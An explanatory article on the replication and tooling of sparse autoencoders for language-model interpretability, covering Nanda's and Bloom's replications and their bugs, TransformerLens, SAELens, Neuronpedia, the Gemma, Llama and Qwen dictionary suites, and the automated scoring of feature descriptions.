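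Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), the long version of a comment that Anthropic published beneath the article, tested the article itself. Nanda wrote his own training code and used a different model, so his work is a re-implementation, although the Anthropic researchers behind the article gave him some advice.

### Collecting the activations

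A re-implementer starts by running text through the model and saving the activations. Bricken and colleagues specified this step exactly. They ran 40 million passages from the Pile through their transformer, recorded the MLP's activations after the ReLU, and kept 250 tokens from each passage, which gave 10 billion samples. They shuffled the samples together and trained for a million steps on batches of 8,192, never reusing a sample.

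Following the recipe requires a laboratory's storage, since ten billion samples of 512 numbers take up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per number. Nanda couldn't store his 2 billion samples, so he kept a buffer of shuffled activations, drew batches from it and refilled it with activations from new text whenever it was half empty. Anthropic's researchers had told him that each batch should contain as few tokens as possible from the same passage. His buffer mostly achieved this, but tokens from one passage still turned up in neighbouring batches. He trained his autoencoders in about 12 hours on a single graphics card.

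A mistake at this stage is hard to see directly because training still runs. The article lists too many tokens per passage and repeated passes over the same data among the causes of dead features, so an unexpectedly large number of them is a reason to check the shuffling before changing anything else.

Nanda also followed the article in training his autoencoders on the MLP's neuron activations, a choice he later doubted. His model's MLP had 2,048 neurons, but its output had only 512 dimensions. Three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space therefore can't affect anything downstream, and an autoencoder uses part of its dictionary to describe them. Anthropic's model had the same proportions, with 512 neurons and 128 output dimensions. Nanda recommended training on the MLP's output instead, but he thought of this only after training his autoencoders.

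### Choosing the dictionary size and the penalty

Anthropic's main dictionary had eight times as many features as the layer had neurons. Nanda copied the ratio, so his dictionary had 16,384 features for 2,048 neurons. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ is harder to choose than the dictionary size.

A small example, which a reader of Conjecture's report proposed in the comments, shows why. Suppose one feature has to reproduce the number 2 and reports a strength $x$. It pays the squared error plus $\lambda$ times its strength:

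$$(2-x)^2+\lambda x$$

The best value is $x = 2-\lambda/2$. When $\lambda$ is 1, the feature's activation is 1.5 instead of 2, an effect called *shrinkage*. When $\lambda$ is 4 or more, the best value is 0, so the feature is inactive even though what it describes is present.

Almost every feature in Nanda's first autoencoders was dead until he reduced the penalty. If the penalty is too low, some features become active on more than one token in a hundred, or even one in ten. This fault is easier to miss. These features make the reconstruction look excellent, but people can rarely interpret them. Replicators therefore plot how often each feature is active and look for a large group between the two extremes.

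Copying a value of $\lambda$ from another project doesn't work. Nanda used 0.003 and Cunningham's team used 0.00086 for some of their dictionaries, but these values aren't comparable because activations differ in size between models and programmers scale the error term differently. The article helped mainly by describing what to monitor. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success and reported finding none. They considered the total information needed to describe the dictionary's output, but this measure sometimes favoured autoencoders with hundreds of features active per token. They ended up using the reconstruction error and the frequency plot, and also reading features by hand.

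### Training the weights

Bricken and colleagues kept every direction in the decoder at length 1. The simplest way is to reset the lengths after each training step, but they found it slightly better to also remove, before the step, the part of the update that points along the existing direction. Nanda removed that part but forgot to reset the lengths. An update at right angles to a direction still lengthens it slightly, which is easy to overlook. A direction of length 1 that moves 0.1 sideways ends up with length $\sqrt{1+0.01}$, or about 1.005, and the excess builds up over many steps. Longer directions let the autoencoder avoid part of the sparsity penalty. Printing the lengths would have revealed the bug, which could otherwise go unnoticed while the loss fell and the features looked sensible. Nanda disclosed it and warned that it might have affected his other results.

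Cunningham's team also disagreed with Anthropic about the encoder. They *tied* its weights to the decoder's, so both used the same direction for each feature, while Anthropic let the directions differ. Nanda followed Anthropic's approach and found that the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5. He concluded that the weights shouldn't be tied.

An example with two features in a plane shows how the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the direction that describes it. Say the first feature has the direction (1, 0) and the second (0.6, 0.8). When only the second is present, with strength 1, the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and measuring it along (1, 0) gives 0.6, a false alarm for the first feature. Measuring with (1, −0.75) instead gives 0 for the second feature and still gives 1 for the first. The cosine similarity between (1,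 0) and (1, −0.75) is 0.8. The more the features crowd together, the more the detecting and describing directions can differ.

Both teams may have been right about their own data. Cunningham and colleagues reported that tying the weights did no harm on the residual stream but sometimes reduced performance on MLP activations, which Anthropic and Nanda were using.

### Features that never switch on

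A dead feature stays dead because training adjusts a feature only when it is active. Anthropic addressed this by *resampling* dead features. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they identified the features that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. They then sampled inputs with probability proportional to the square of the autoencoder's loss, which favored inputs it reconstructed badly. Each dead feature got one of these inputs as its new direction, with small encoder weights so that it would start out weakly active.

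The article described this procedure step by step, but Nanda took what he called "the lazy route" and gave new random weights to any feature that was active on fewer than one token in 100,000. He never used the full procedure, so his results don't test it, but the difference between the two dictionaries is large.

| | Anthropic's run A/1 | Nanda's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 512 | 2,048 |
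| Features in the dictionary | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Activation samples used | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Dead features | 168 (4%) | none found |
| Very rarely active features | 292 (7%) | about 9,800 (60%) |
| Ordinary features left | 3,636 | about 6,600 |
| Ordinary features per neuron | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Loss recovered | 79% | 92% |

Nanda's dictionary was nominally eight times as large as the layer, but only a little over three times as large once he set aside the features that did almost nothing. Removing them reduced the loss recovered from 92% to 91%.

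The two percentages for rare features rely on different definitions of "rare". Anthropic counted features active on fewer than one example in a million that also had other unusual properties. Nanda's threshold was one token in 10,000, a hundred times looser, and most of his rare features were just below it. Some of Anthropic's ordinary features would have counted as rare under his threshold. He had reason to set it there, because his features formed two clearly separate groups and the rare ones he looked at made no sense to him.

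The encoder directions of Nanda's rare features were nearly identical, with 97.5% of them having a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their average. On one input, 95% of the features were active at once. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely. He trained another autoencoder from a different random starting point and got almost the same shared encoder direction, with a similarity of 0.96. When he forced the features away from it, a new cluster formed around another direction. He couldn't work out what the original direction meant, but because it had reappeared in the second autoencoder, he guessed that it reflected something true about the model.

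A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these were dying features, all pushed towards whichever direction made them active least often. In February 2024 Anthropic published a related explanation. Its autoencoders subtract a fixed offset from the activations before encoding them. Some neurons are almost always close to zero, so after the subtraction their values are nearly the same on every token. If that value is −0.1, an encoder weight of 5 on that neuron lowers the feature's raw value by 0.5 every time. Training pushes useless features to be less active, and one way to do this is to put weight on these neurons. The useless features all end up with weight on the same neurons, so they point the same way.

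Anthropic called this a potential explanation, though it had confirmed some of the implications on larger models. If the explanation is right, the shared direction came from the training recipe interacting with a few quiet neurons, and a direction can recur under a second random seed for reasons unrelated to what the model represents. That would not settle whether useful features recur in large models.

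### Measuring the result

The gap between Nanda's 92% and Anthropic's 79% doesn't show that his autoencoder was better, because the models, dictionaries and penalties all differed. He also reported that replacing the MLP's activations with their average recovered 25% of the loss without using any features. Measured from that baseline, his autoencoder recovered 67 of the remaining 75 points, or about 89%.

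Nanda then read the first eight features outside the rare cluster, and six seemed interpretable. One was active in headlines and text in title case, and another on phrases such as "and I", where it raised the probability of "'ll" as the next token. Nanda said he hadn't studied this rigorously. Eight features read by one person are very little evidence compared with Anthropic's test, in which a co-author scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. But Nanda had no stake in Anthropic's article.

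Nanda also checked whether the features were just individual neurons. For each feature, he squared the decoder weights and calculated how much of the total came from the few largest. In about 92% of features, the ten largest neurons together accounted for less than 35% of the total. Another 4% were dominated by a single neuron, and 4% by a handful. This surprised him because he had expected interpretable features to involve few neurons. Anthropic's Arabic feature was also spread across many neurons, 27 of which had weights of at least 0.1. Someone reading the neurons one by one would therefore have missed most of what the autoencoder found.

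### Ghost gradients in GPT-2

Anthropic's article covered a one-layer model. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom, whose mentors in a training programme included Nanda, released autoencoders for the residual stream at all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) describes dictionaries of about 25,000 features each, trained on 300 million tokens in about three hours. A week earlier, an autoencoder with 50,000 features and three rounds of resampling had taken him 20 hours to train.

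He attributed much of the improvement to *ghost gradients*, a technique from an Anthropic update the previous month. It adds a loss term that trains dead features to predict the autoencoder's current error, so they are updated even though they don't activate. In the first four layers, 80% to 86% of his features were alive, and from layer 6 onwards all of them were.

Within a day of the post, someone noticed an error in Bloom's code. Ghost gradients are supposed to take the exponential of a dead feature's raw value, which is negative and varies with the input. A raw value of −3, for example, should give about 0.05. Bloom's code applied a ReLU first, which turned −3 into 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1. The code therefore gave every dead feature a strength of 1 on every token. Because a ReLU is flat below zero, the extra term also couldn't correct the encoder weights that were keeping these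 features silent.

Bloom ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one ingredient at a time. The autoencoders were still quite good, but a bug had kept ghost gradients from working as intended. Most of the later layers' success came from the smaller dictionary, since an autoencoder with fewer features has fewer dead ones. He had halved the dictionary at about the time he added ghost gradients, so the good results hid the bug. A correct version reduced the number of dead features further.

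Anthropic's ghost-gradient code also had a bug, which made it treat every feature as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The team found ghost gradients a big improvement on one-layer models but saw little difference on larger ones, and later marked that assessment as out of date.

Another researcher also used the released weights to recompute Bloom's figures for two layers. The number of active features agreed, but the loss with the autoencoder in place was much worse than Bloom had reported. The researcher thought it equally likely that the bug was in their own code. After the two had compared datasets, padding and offsets, Logan Riggs Smith found that the difference came from passage length. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, while the other researcher had used longer ones, and the autoencoders did markedly worse beyond 128 tokens.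 When the researcher recomputed the figures using only 128 tokens, they matched Bloom's.

Both sets of figures were correct, but running these autoencoders on GPT-2 with a long document would have given much worse results than those in the published table. The checker's own autoencoders, trained on a Pythia model, didn't have the problem, perhaps because GPT-2 handles word positions differently. The exchange took place in the comments under the post and needed only the weights, some evaluation code and two people willing to consider that they had made a mistake.

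Even on short passages, replacing GPT-2's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions made its predictions worse. With the autoencoder at the last layer, the loss rose from about 3.3 to 3.57, so the model gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability on average. One commenter doubted that features with errors this large could reflect the variables the network actually computes with. Bloom agreed that his scores were good mainly compared with his earlier attempts.

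### Keeping only the strongest features

Resampling and ghost gradients are both meant to revive features after the penalty has helped to kill them. Anthropic also tried changing the penalty itself, using one that levels off for strong features so that it would no longer shrink them. The new autoencoders recovered more loss at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret, and the most frequent were active on more than 10% of tokens. The team put the idea aside. A replicator who looked only at loss recovered and L0 would have counted the change as a clear improvement.

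A *top-k* autoencoder drops the penalty. At each token it keeps the $k$ largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. In the earlier example, a feature that has to reproduce the number 2 can now have a strength of 2. Bricken and colleagues had mentioned the method in 2023 as an already known way to encourage sparsity, and OpenAI's researchers applied it to language models in 2024.

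Top-k removes one cause of dead features, since nothing pushes a useful feature's strength towards zero any more. The other cause remains because a feature that never makes it into the top $k$ still gets no corrections, so the autoencoder needs an additional way to revive it.

These recipes are now out of date. Anthropic published another set of training techniques in January 2025, co-written by Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the outside paper in 2023. Recent guidance is a better starting point for training an autoencoder today, but the 2023 appendix shows what the early replicators were working with.

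### A verdict on the core claim

Bricken and colleagues considered their most important claim to be that sparse autoencoders can extract features much more specific than neurons. Other work has confirmed this for small models. Nanda's replication found readable features in a different one-layer model, and his measurements showed that few of them were single neurons. He didn't score neurons for comparison, so the evidence that features are more specific depends on Cunningham and colleagues, whose features scored higher on average than the model's raw dimensions, though by very little in the last layer. Bloom's browsing of GPT-2's features also supports the claim.

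Nanda and Bloom both got readable features despite bugs in their code. Nanda's decoder vectors had the wrong lengths and more than half his dictionary was wasted, and Bloom's fix for dead features didn't work. This strengthens this verdict in one respect, because the finding doesn't depend on following Anthropic's method closely. But it also means that readable features don't show that the code is correct.

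The reproductions supported only the fairly modest claim that these features are easier to understand than neurons. They did not settle whether the features are the units that the model itself uses. Anthropic extended the method to an eight-layer model and again found interpretable features, but acknowledged that it had no clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had found all of them.

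## Sharing the code and the trained dictionaries

Bloom's ghost-gradient bug was found within a day because he had put his code online. But most early replicators still wrote much the same code from scratch, and each of them could forget a step. From 2022 onwards, a few programmers turned such scripts into libraries that anyone can install, and companies began to publish dictionaries that few universities could have afforded to train.

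### Reading a model's activations

To reproduce an interpretability result on an open-weight model, researchers first need to record the model's activations while it runs and change some of them. When Neel Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried to do research on his own, he found good open-source software for using and training models but very little for this kind of work. In his notes on TransformerLens, the library he released in 2022, he describes himself as "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He credits the interface of Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, as a heavy influence on TransformerLens, which outsiders use partly to check Anthropic's claims.

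TransformerLens loads an open model by name, stores any activation the user requests, and runs the user's own functions during the computation. To switch off an attention head, for example, a researcher adds a function that replaces its output with zeros or an average. The library's list of projects includes Nanda's Othello experiment and Connor Kissane's partial replication of the induction-head article. It also includes a study in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues tried to predict properties of a text from only a few neurons, and one in which Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for the parts of a model that matter for a task.

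Nanda wanted the same analysis code to run on many models, so he wrote a single transformer and mapped every supported model into it. This made adding new models laborious, and the library's copy could differ from the original on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. In *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026), Jonah Larson, who became the library's main maintainer in February 2026, calls any such difference "a latent source of bugs". An earlier update, listed in TransformerLens' *Releases*, corrected how the library handled RoPE, the method Meta's Llama models use to keep track of word order. The maintainers described the fix as minor, but a model with slightly wrong word positions can still produce fluent text, so this kind of error may affect many experiments unnoticed.

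Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face version of each model and wraps a common interface around it. It supports about 9,000 models, and an automatic test compares the wrapped model's output with the original's.

The new version of TransformerLens also changed a default setting that can alter published results. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and only the differences between scores affect its predictions, so scores of 6, 5 and 4 for three tokens are equivalent to 1, 0 and −1. Earlier versions centred the scores on zero by default. Suppose an attention head adds 6, 5 and 4 to the three scores. Without centring, it appears to favour all three tokens, but with centring it favours the first and works against the third. The migration guide lists this type of analysis as one that may need the old adjustments, which users now have to switch on themselves.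 Two people can follow the same article on the same model and get different tables without either making a mistake, so replicators need to report the version and settings they used.

### From Bloom's scripts to SAELens

TransformerLens briefly had its own support for sparse autoencoders. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer announced that he had removed it and sent users to Joseph Bloom's library. Bloom's training code had become SAELens, which he wrote with Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. SAELens version 6 came out in July 2025, according to piwheels' *sae-lens*, a list of the package's releases.

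SAELens standardises three things that replicators used to decide for themselves. One command downloads any group's published autoencoder, provided somebody has written a loader for its format. A configuration file stored with the weights records how the group trained it. Every autoencoder has the same functions for turning activations into feature strengths and back. These functions don't depend on TransformerLens, so a researcher can also collect the activations with nnsight, another library for reading and changing a model's internals, or directly through Hugging Face's software. EleutherAI has a separate library for training autoencoders, called sparsify.

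The shared format is most useful for comparisons. A researcher with a new test of feature quality can write it once and run it on dictionaries from Google, Fudan University and a graduate student. Someone who doubts a published number can load the same weights and recompute it, as Bloom's critic did in 2024, without guessing how the original author stored the offsets.

SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* marks the design that Bricken and colleagues used and the top-k design as "legacy", and recommends two newer ones for most purposes. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ features per token across a batch, whereas top-k keeps exactly $k$ on every token. With $k$ at 50 and a batch of two tokens, BatchTopK keeps the 100 strongest features across both, so a complicated token might get 70 and a simple one 30. The other recommended design is JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind used for its dictionaries.

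The maintainers also warn that their default settings may not be the best for real models, and advise users to copy the settings from an existing autoencoder's configuration file. Copying a value of $\lambda$ is more useful in SAELens than it was in 2023, because users who choose the same options define $\lambda$ the same way. But copying a file also copies any mistakes in it.

Two fixes from 10 October 2025 in SAELens' *Releases* (2025) show the sort of mistake that shared code can spread. The function for evaluating an autoencoder had a different default when called from a program than when run from the command line, so the same weights could get different scores. The example notebooks, which beginners tend to copy, also read the setting that controls whether a special marker goes at the start of each text from the wrong place. This matters because the activations on this marker can be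 very unlike those on ordinary words.

The separate rebuilds of Anthropic's toy models were unlikely to share a bug. When everyone installs one library, a single fault can give them all the same wrong answer, so their agreement is much less reassuring. But more users are likely to notice the fault, and one correction reaches everyone who updates. A cautious replicator can use the library for most of the work and then recompute the main result with different software.

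This arrangement also depends on a few people being paid to maintain the code. Bryce Meyer, Larson's predecessor, wrote on Manifund, a site that funds small projects, that full-time development of TransformerLens was funded only until the end of the year.

### Looking up a feature on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia lets people examine features without installing anything. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, where visitors can now search more than 50 million features and other directions. Each feature has a page showing the texts that activate it most strongly, the tokens it makes more likely, and how often it is active. Visitors can also enter their own text to see which features respond, or use a feature to steer a model. Programs can do the same through an API that opened in March 2024.

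Neuronpedia users can test a feature's description on their own text, which readers of Anthropic's 2023 article could not do. If the site says a feature represents legal language, for example, a user can type in a shopping list and see whether the feature activates. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts its interface.

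The site's records can also prevent disputes like the one over Bloom's loss figures. Neuronpedia's page for one of his autoencoders, *6-RES-JB*, now lists the training dataset, the number of features (24,576), the point in GPT-2 that it reads and the passage length of 128 tokens, so anyone planning to run it on long documents can see the problem beforehand.

Anthropic is one of the funders of Neuronpedia, where outsiders test the company's methods. There is little sign that its funding limits what the site hosts. Neuronpedia carries dictionaries from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba, and a Stanford project called "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

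Neuronpedia also hosts the results of SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing training methods. *SAEBench* describes a collection of seven types of autoencoder, trained at three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers standardised the training settings, so a difference between two types is less likely to come from one having been tuned more carefully.

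### Gemma Scope

Until mid-2024, published dictionaries mostly covered small models or a single layer of a larger one. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) set out to cover every layer of a modern open-weight family, Google's Gemma 2. Tom Lieberum, who had looked for induction heads in GPT-2 as a master's student, and Nanda had both once commented on Anthropic's articles from outside. By then they had joined Google DeepMind, where they could use a large company's computers.

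For the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the team trained autoencoders at three points in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It used two dictionary sizes at each point, which makes 408 combinations across the models' 26 and 42 layers. The team added further sizes at selected layers, up to about a million features, and covered three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It also published several versions of each autoencoder with different L0 values, so the release contains over 2,000 autoencoders. The main set has more than 30 million features, although Lieberum and colleagues say many probably overlap.

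Nanda's 2023 replication needed a single graphics card, while Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Its team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Recording 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model fills about 100 tebibytes, roughly ten times what Anthropic's entire 2023 sample would need. Even so, the team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

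The JumpReLU design gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$. A raw value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases} z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The training loss penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. The earlier feature that had to reproduce the number 2 shrank to 1.5 with $\lambda$ at 1. Under the new penalty, any strength above zero adds the same 1 to the loss, so the best strength for that feature is exactly 2. This gives a loss of 1, compared with a squared error of 4 if the feature were off. If it had to reproduce 0.5, it would stay off, because the squared error would be only 0.25. The new penalty determines whether a feature is active without distorting how strong it is.

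A count has no slope for training to follow, so the team estimated one from raw values in a band around the threshold. The width of this band is another setting someone must choose. If it is too wide, the sparse autoencoders reconstruct poorly, and if it is too narrow, the thresholds fail to train at all.

Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it reconstructed activations slightly better than rival designs at the same L0. However, people who rated how easy the features were to understand found little difference between the designs. A test that used a language model's descriptions to predict when each feature would be active also showed little difference.

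### What carried over to Gemma 2

The suite was large enough for DeepMind to test whether findings from smaller models still held, and one did not. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda had studied transcoders on GPT-2 small and found that, at the same L0, they harmed the model's predictions less than sparse autoencoders did. Lieberum and colleagues trained a full set of transcoders on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that inserting them raised the model's loss more than inserting the autoencoders for MLP outputs did.

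They offered several explanations. Transcoders may work poorly on larger or newer models, since Gemma 2's MLPs have a different design from GPT-2's. JumpReLU, or some other change in training, may help autoencoders more than transcoders. Or one team may have made a mistake in its code. The model, the activation function and the training recipe all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. The GPT-2 finding remains tentative until someone varies these factors one at a time. Nanda co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement doesn't reflect rivalry between groups.

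The transcoders also had to be loaded with particular settings. At the time, TransformerLens by default made two adjustments that are incompatible with Gemma 2's design and a third that the transcoders depend on. The team printed the exact loading code in its paper. Anyone who ignored it would have given the transcoders inputs unlike those they were trained on.

Another finding held up better. Companies usually train a *base model* on general text, then train it further into a chat version that answers users' requests. Connor Kissane and colleagues had reported that autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on its chat version. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by generating 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and inserting autoencoders trained on either version into that chat model. The base model's autoencoders raised the loss only slightly more than the chat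 model's did.

The base autoencoders fell further behind on *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), which is an autoencoder's reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the average. The team's guess was that chat training mostly adjusts the importance of existing features but also adds some that barely affect the next token, and that a base dictionary misses these. A researcher looking for features specific to chat, such as refusing a request, shouldn't assume that a base dictionary contains them just because the loss looks fine.

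Gemma Scope's performance also varies with the text. Of the parts of the Pile the team tested, the autoencoders did best on mathematics exercises and worst on Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The team thinks the Europarl result was poor because the training text was mostly English. A study that uses Gemma Scope to examine multilingual features therefore relies on the kind of text on which its dictionaries did worst.

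### Llama, Qwen and a second Gemma Scope

Fudan University's OpenMOSS team produced a comparable suite, Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team trained 256 dictionaries, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000 at each of four points in each of the model's 32 layers (the same three as DeepMind, plus a transcoder). The team used a modified top-k method that gradually lowers $k$ during training and converts the finished autoencoders to JumpReLU.

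Goodfire, an interpretability company, released autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire says in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* that the autoencoders power its product, an interface for examining and controlling a model's internals. The company therefore had a commercial reason both to make them good and to present them favorably.

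DeepMind released a second suite in December 2025, although by then the team had given basic research on such tools a lower priority, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with autoencoders and transcoders at every layer. For each, the team also made a version for the chat model by continuing to train the base autoencoder on the chat model's own replies.

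McDougall and colleagues also trained dictionaries that span several layers, because a model may build up one feature over many layers, and single-layer dictionaries would then count it more than once. If each feature can write to its own layer and every later one, a 20-layer model needs 210 tables of decoder weights instead of 20, so the team trained the full cross-layer version only for the two smallest models. For all five models, it trained a type that needs less compute, called a *crosscoder*, on four layers.

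The second suite also improved on the first by including, for some settings, autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point. Outsiders can now check whether a feature they found in Gemma 3 turns up again in another training run, without training a second autoencoder themselves. A feature that fails to recur would be a warning sign, though Nanda's 2023 experiment showed why a recurring direction proves nothing by itself.

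The Qwen team at Alibaba made the largest release of 2026 outside Google. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists 14 sets of autoencoders for seven of the team's own models, including two *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. All the autoencoders take the residual stream as input and keep either 50 or 100 features per token. In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud (2026) presented interpretability as a way to analyse models after they are developed and possibly to drive their development.

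The suites differ most in what an outsider could rebuild. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them and adds a suite for the chat versions of Qwen3.

| Release | Models covered | What it reads or imitates | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders for 2B | Google's own |
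| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders | SlimPajama (public) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders; multi-layer dictionaries | Google's own; public prompts for chat versions |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct suite | Chat versions of Qwen3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

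DeepMind published Gemma Scope's weights under a licence that allows almost any use, but it did not publish the training text or code. Outsiders can fully examine the finished autoencoders, but they can't check that the described procedure produces them. The Qwen3-Instruct suite used public training text partly for this reason.

### Testing a lab's dictionaries

Lieberum and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope mostly on text similar to its training data, in passages of 1,024 tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 44 published autoencoders from Google, Fudan and OpenAI on 128-token passages of Wikipedia text. The concern was that an autoencoder can get a good average score by accurately reconstructing the few activations that are enormously larger than the rest, while doing worse on those that carry most of the content. The study therefore reported a "content"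 FVU (fraction of variance unexplained) alongside the ordinary one.

Two of the Gemma 2 2B autoencoders, both at layer 6, had ordinary errors of 0.226 and 0.186 and content errors of 0.238 and 0.197. The content errors were 5–6% higher, so very large activations had made these two autoencoders look only slightly better. Google's L0 labels for them, 36 and 70, were close to the 38.3 and 76.1 that the study measured on its own text.

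The same study could not find the exact cut-off that Alibaba's Qwen team uses to discard unusually large activations. Anyone who recomputes the reconstruction error therefore has to choose one, and a stricter cut-off removes more of these activations. If the new figure differs from Alibaba's, nobody can tell whether the autoencoder or the cut-off is responsible. OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders need several steps of their own, including subtracting an average and rescaling each activation, before their scores are meaningful.

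A lab's release makes such tests possible but is not itself a test. DeepMind chose Gemma Scope's models, layers, training text and range of L0, and ran the first evaluations itself. Studies that use its dictionaries inherit those choices. If twenty papers find the same thing in Gemma Scope, they are not independent evidence that sparse autoencoders in general find it, because the papers may share a quirk of one training run. SAELens makes this overlap more likely by labeling many Gemma Scope autoencoders "canonical", so users can easily load one without noticing that DeepMind published several others for the same layer.

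Negative results are harder to blame on poor training when they come from dictionaries that a leading lab trained using a fifth of the computation that went into GPT-3. When a student with one graphics card trains an autoencoder and finds nothing useful in it, a defender of the method can reasonably blame the training, as Conjecture's team did with its own first attempt. DeepMind's researchers invited scrutiny of their dictionaries. In their list of open problems for Gemma Scope, they asked whether sparse autoencoders find a model's "true" concepts, and whether claims that people can interpret the features hold up under testing. By 2025, in the list for the second suite, they also asked how the autoencoders compare with simpler methods on practical tasks.

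## Checking the descriptions given to features

Spending one minute on each feature in Gemma Scope's main set would take more than 57 years without a break, so researchers have language models write most of the descriptions. Because a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, researchers usually count a feature as interpretable only if its description predicts when the feature is active.

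### From examples to a score

Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure of this kind to score Pythia features. A researcher records where the feature is active in a large amount of text. One language model, the *explainer*, reads some of those passages with the active tokens marked and writes the description. Another, the *scorer*, uses the description to predict the feature's activity in new passages, and a program checks the predictions. The two can be copies of the same model, as long as the scorer never sees the explainer's passages.

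OpenAI developed the method and first used it on neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. GPT-4 then used each description to guess how active the neuron would be on every token, a test called *simulation*. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. Suppose a neuron is active only on the third of five tokens. If GPT-4 also guesses activity only on the third token, the score is 1, however strong it guesses the activity to be. If it guesses equal activity on the second and third tokens, the score falls to about 0.61.

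In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, but said that the "vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly and that humans wrote better ones. Scores rose when GPT-4 was prompted to come up with counterexamples and revise its description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the scores of 400 of the neurons OpenAI had scored, using OpenAI's published predictions, and got the same values, which averaged 0.16.

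OpenAI's claim about its highest-scoring neurons was fairly narrow. A score of 0.8 meant that, according to GPT-4, the description accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". OpenAI released the descriptions, scores and code, so others could check whether a description also covered the rest of the neuron's behavior.

### Testing the best 300 descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. The researchers checked each description in two ways. First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, and the researchers counted how often the neuron was active on those words or phrases. Second, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5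 judged whether the description covered them.

The neurons were active on only 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions (the *precision*), and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text on which the neurons were active (the *recall*). For example, one neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The researchers checked GPT-3.5's sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and removed the rest, so its errors can't explain much of the mismatch.

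Within the sample, descriptions with higher OpenAI scores did no better on the new test. But the sample included only scores between 0.8 and 1, so this doesn't show that the scores are worthless.

A description can score well despite errors because OpenAI's test used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is $1-0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the mistake would leave the score unchanged about 99.5% of the time.

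Huang and colleagues tested weak activity as well as the strongest, so their results don't contradict what OpenAI said about the strongest. But even the best descriptions of when the neurons are active hold only with qualifications.

### Cheaper tests from EleutherAI

Simulation is also expensive, because the scorer has to process a long prompt and give a value for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI released an open-source pipeline with cheaper tests. It estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the prices of the time. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

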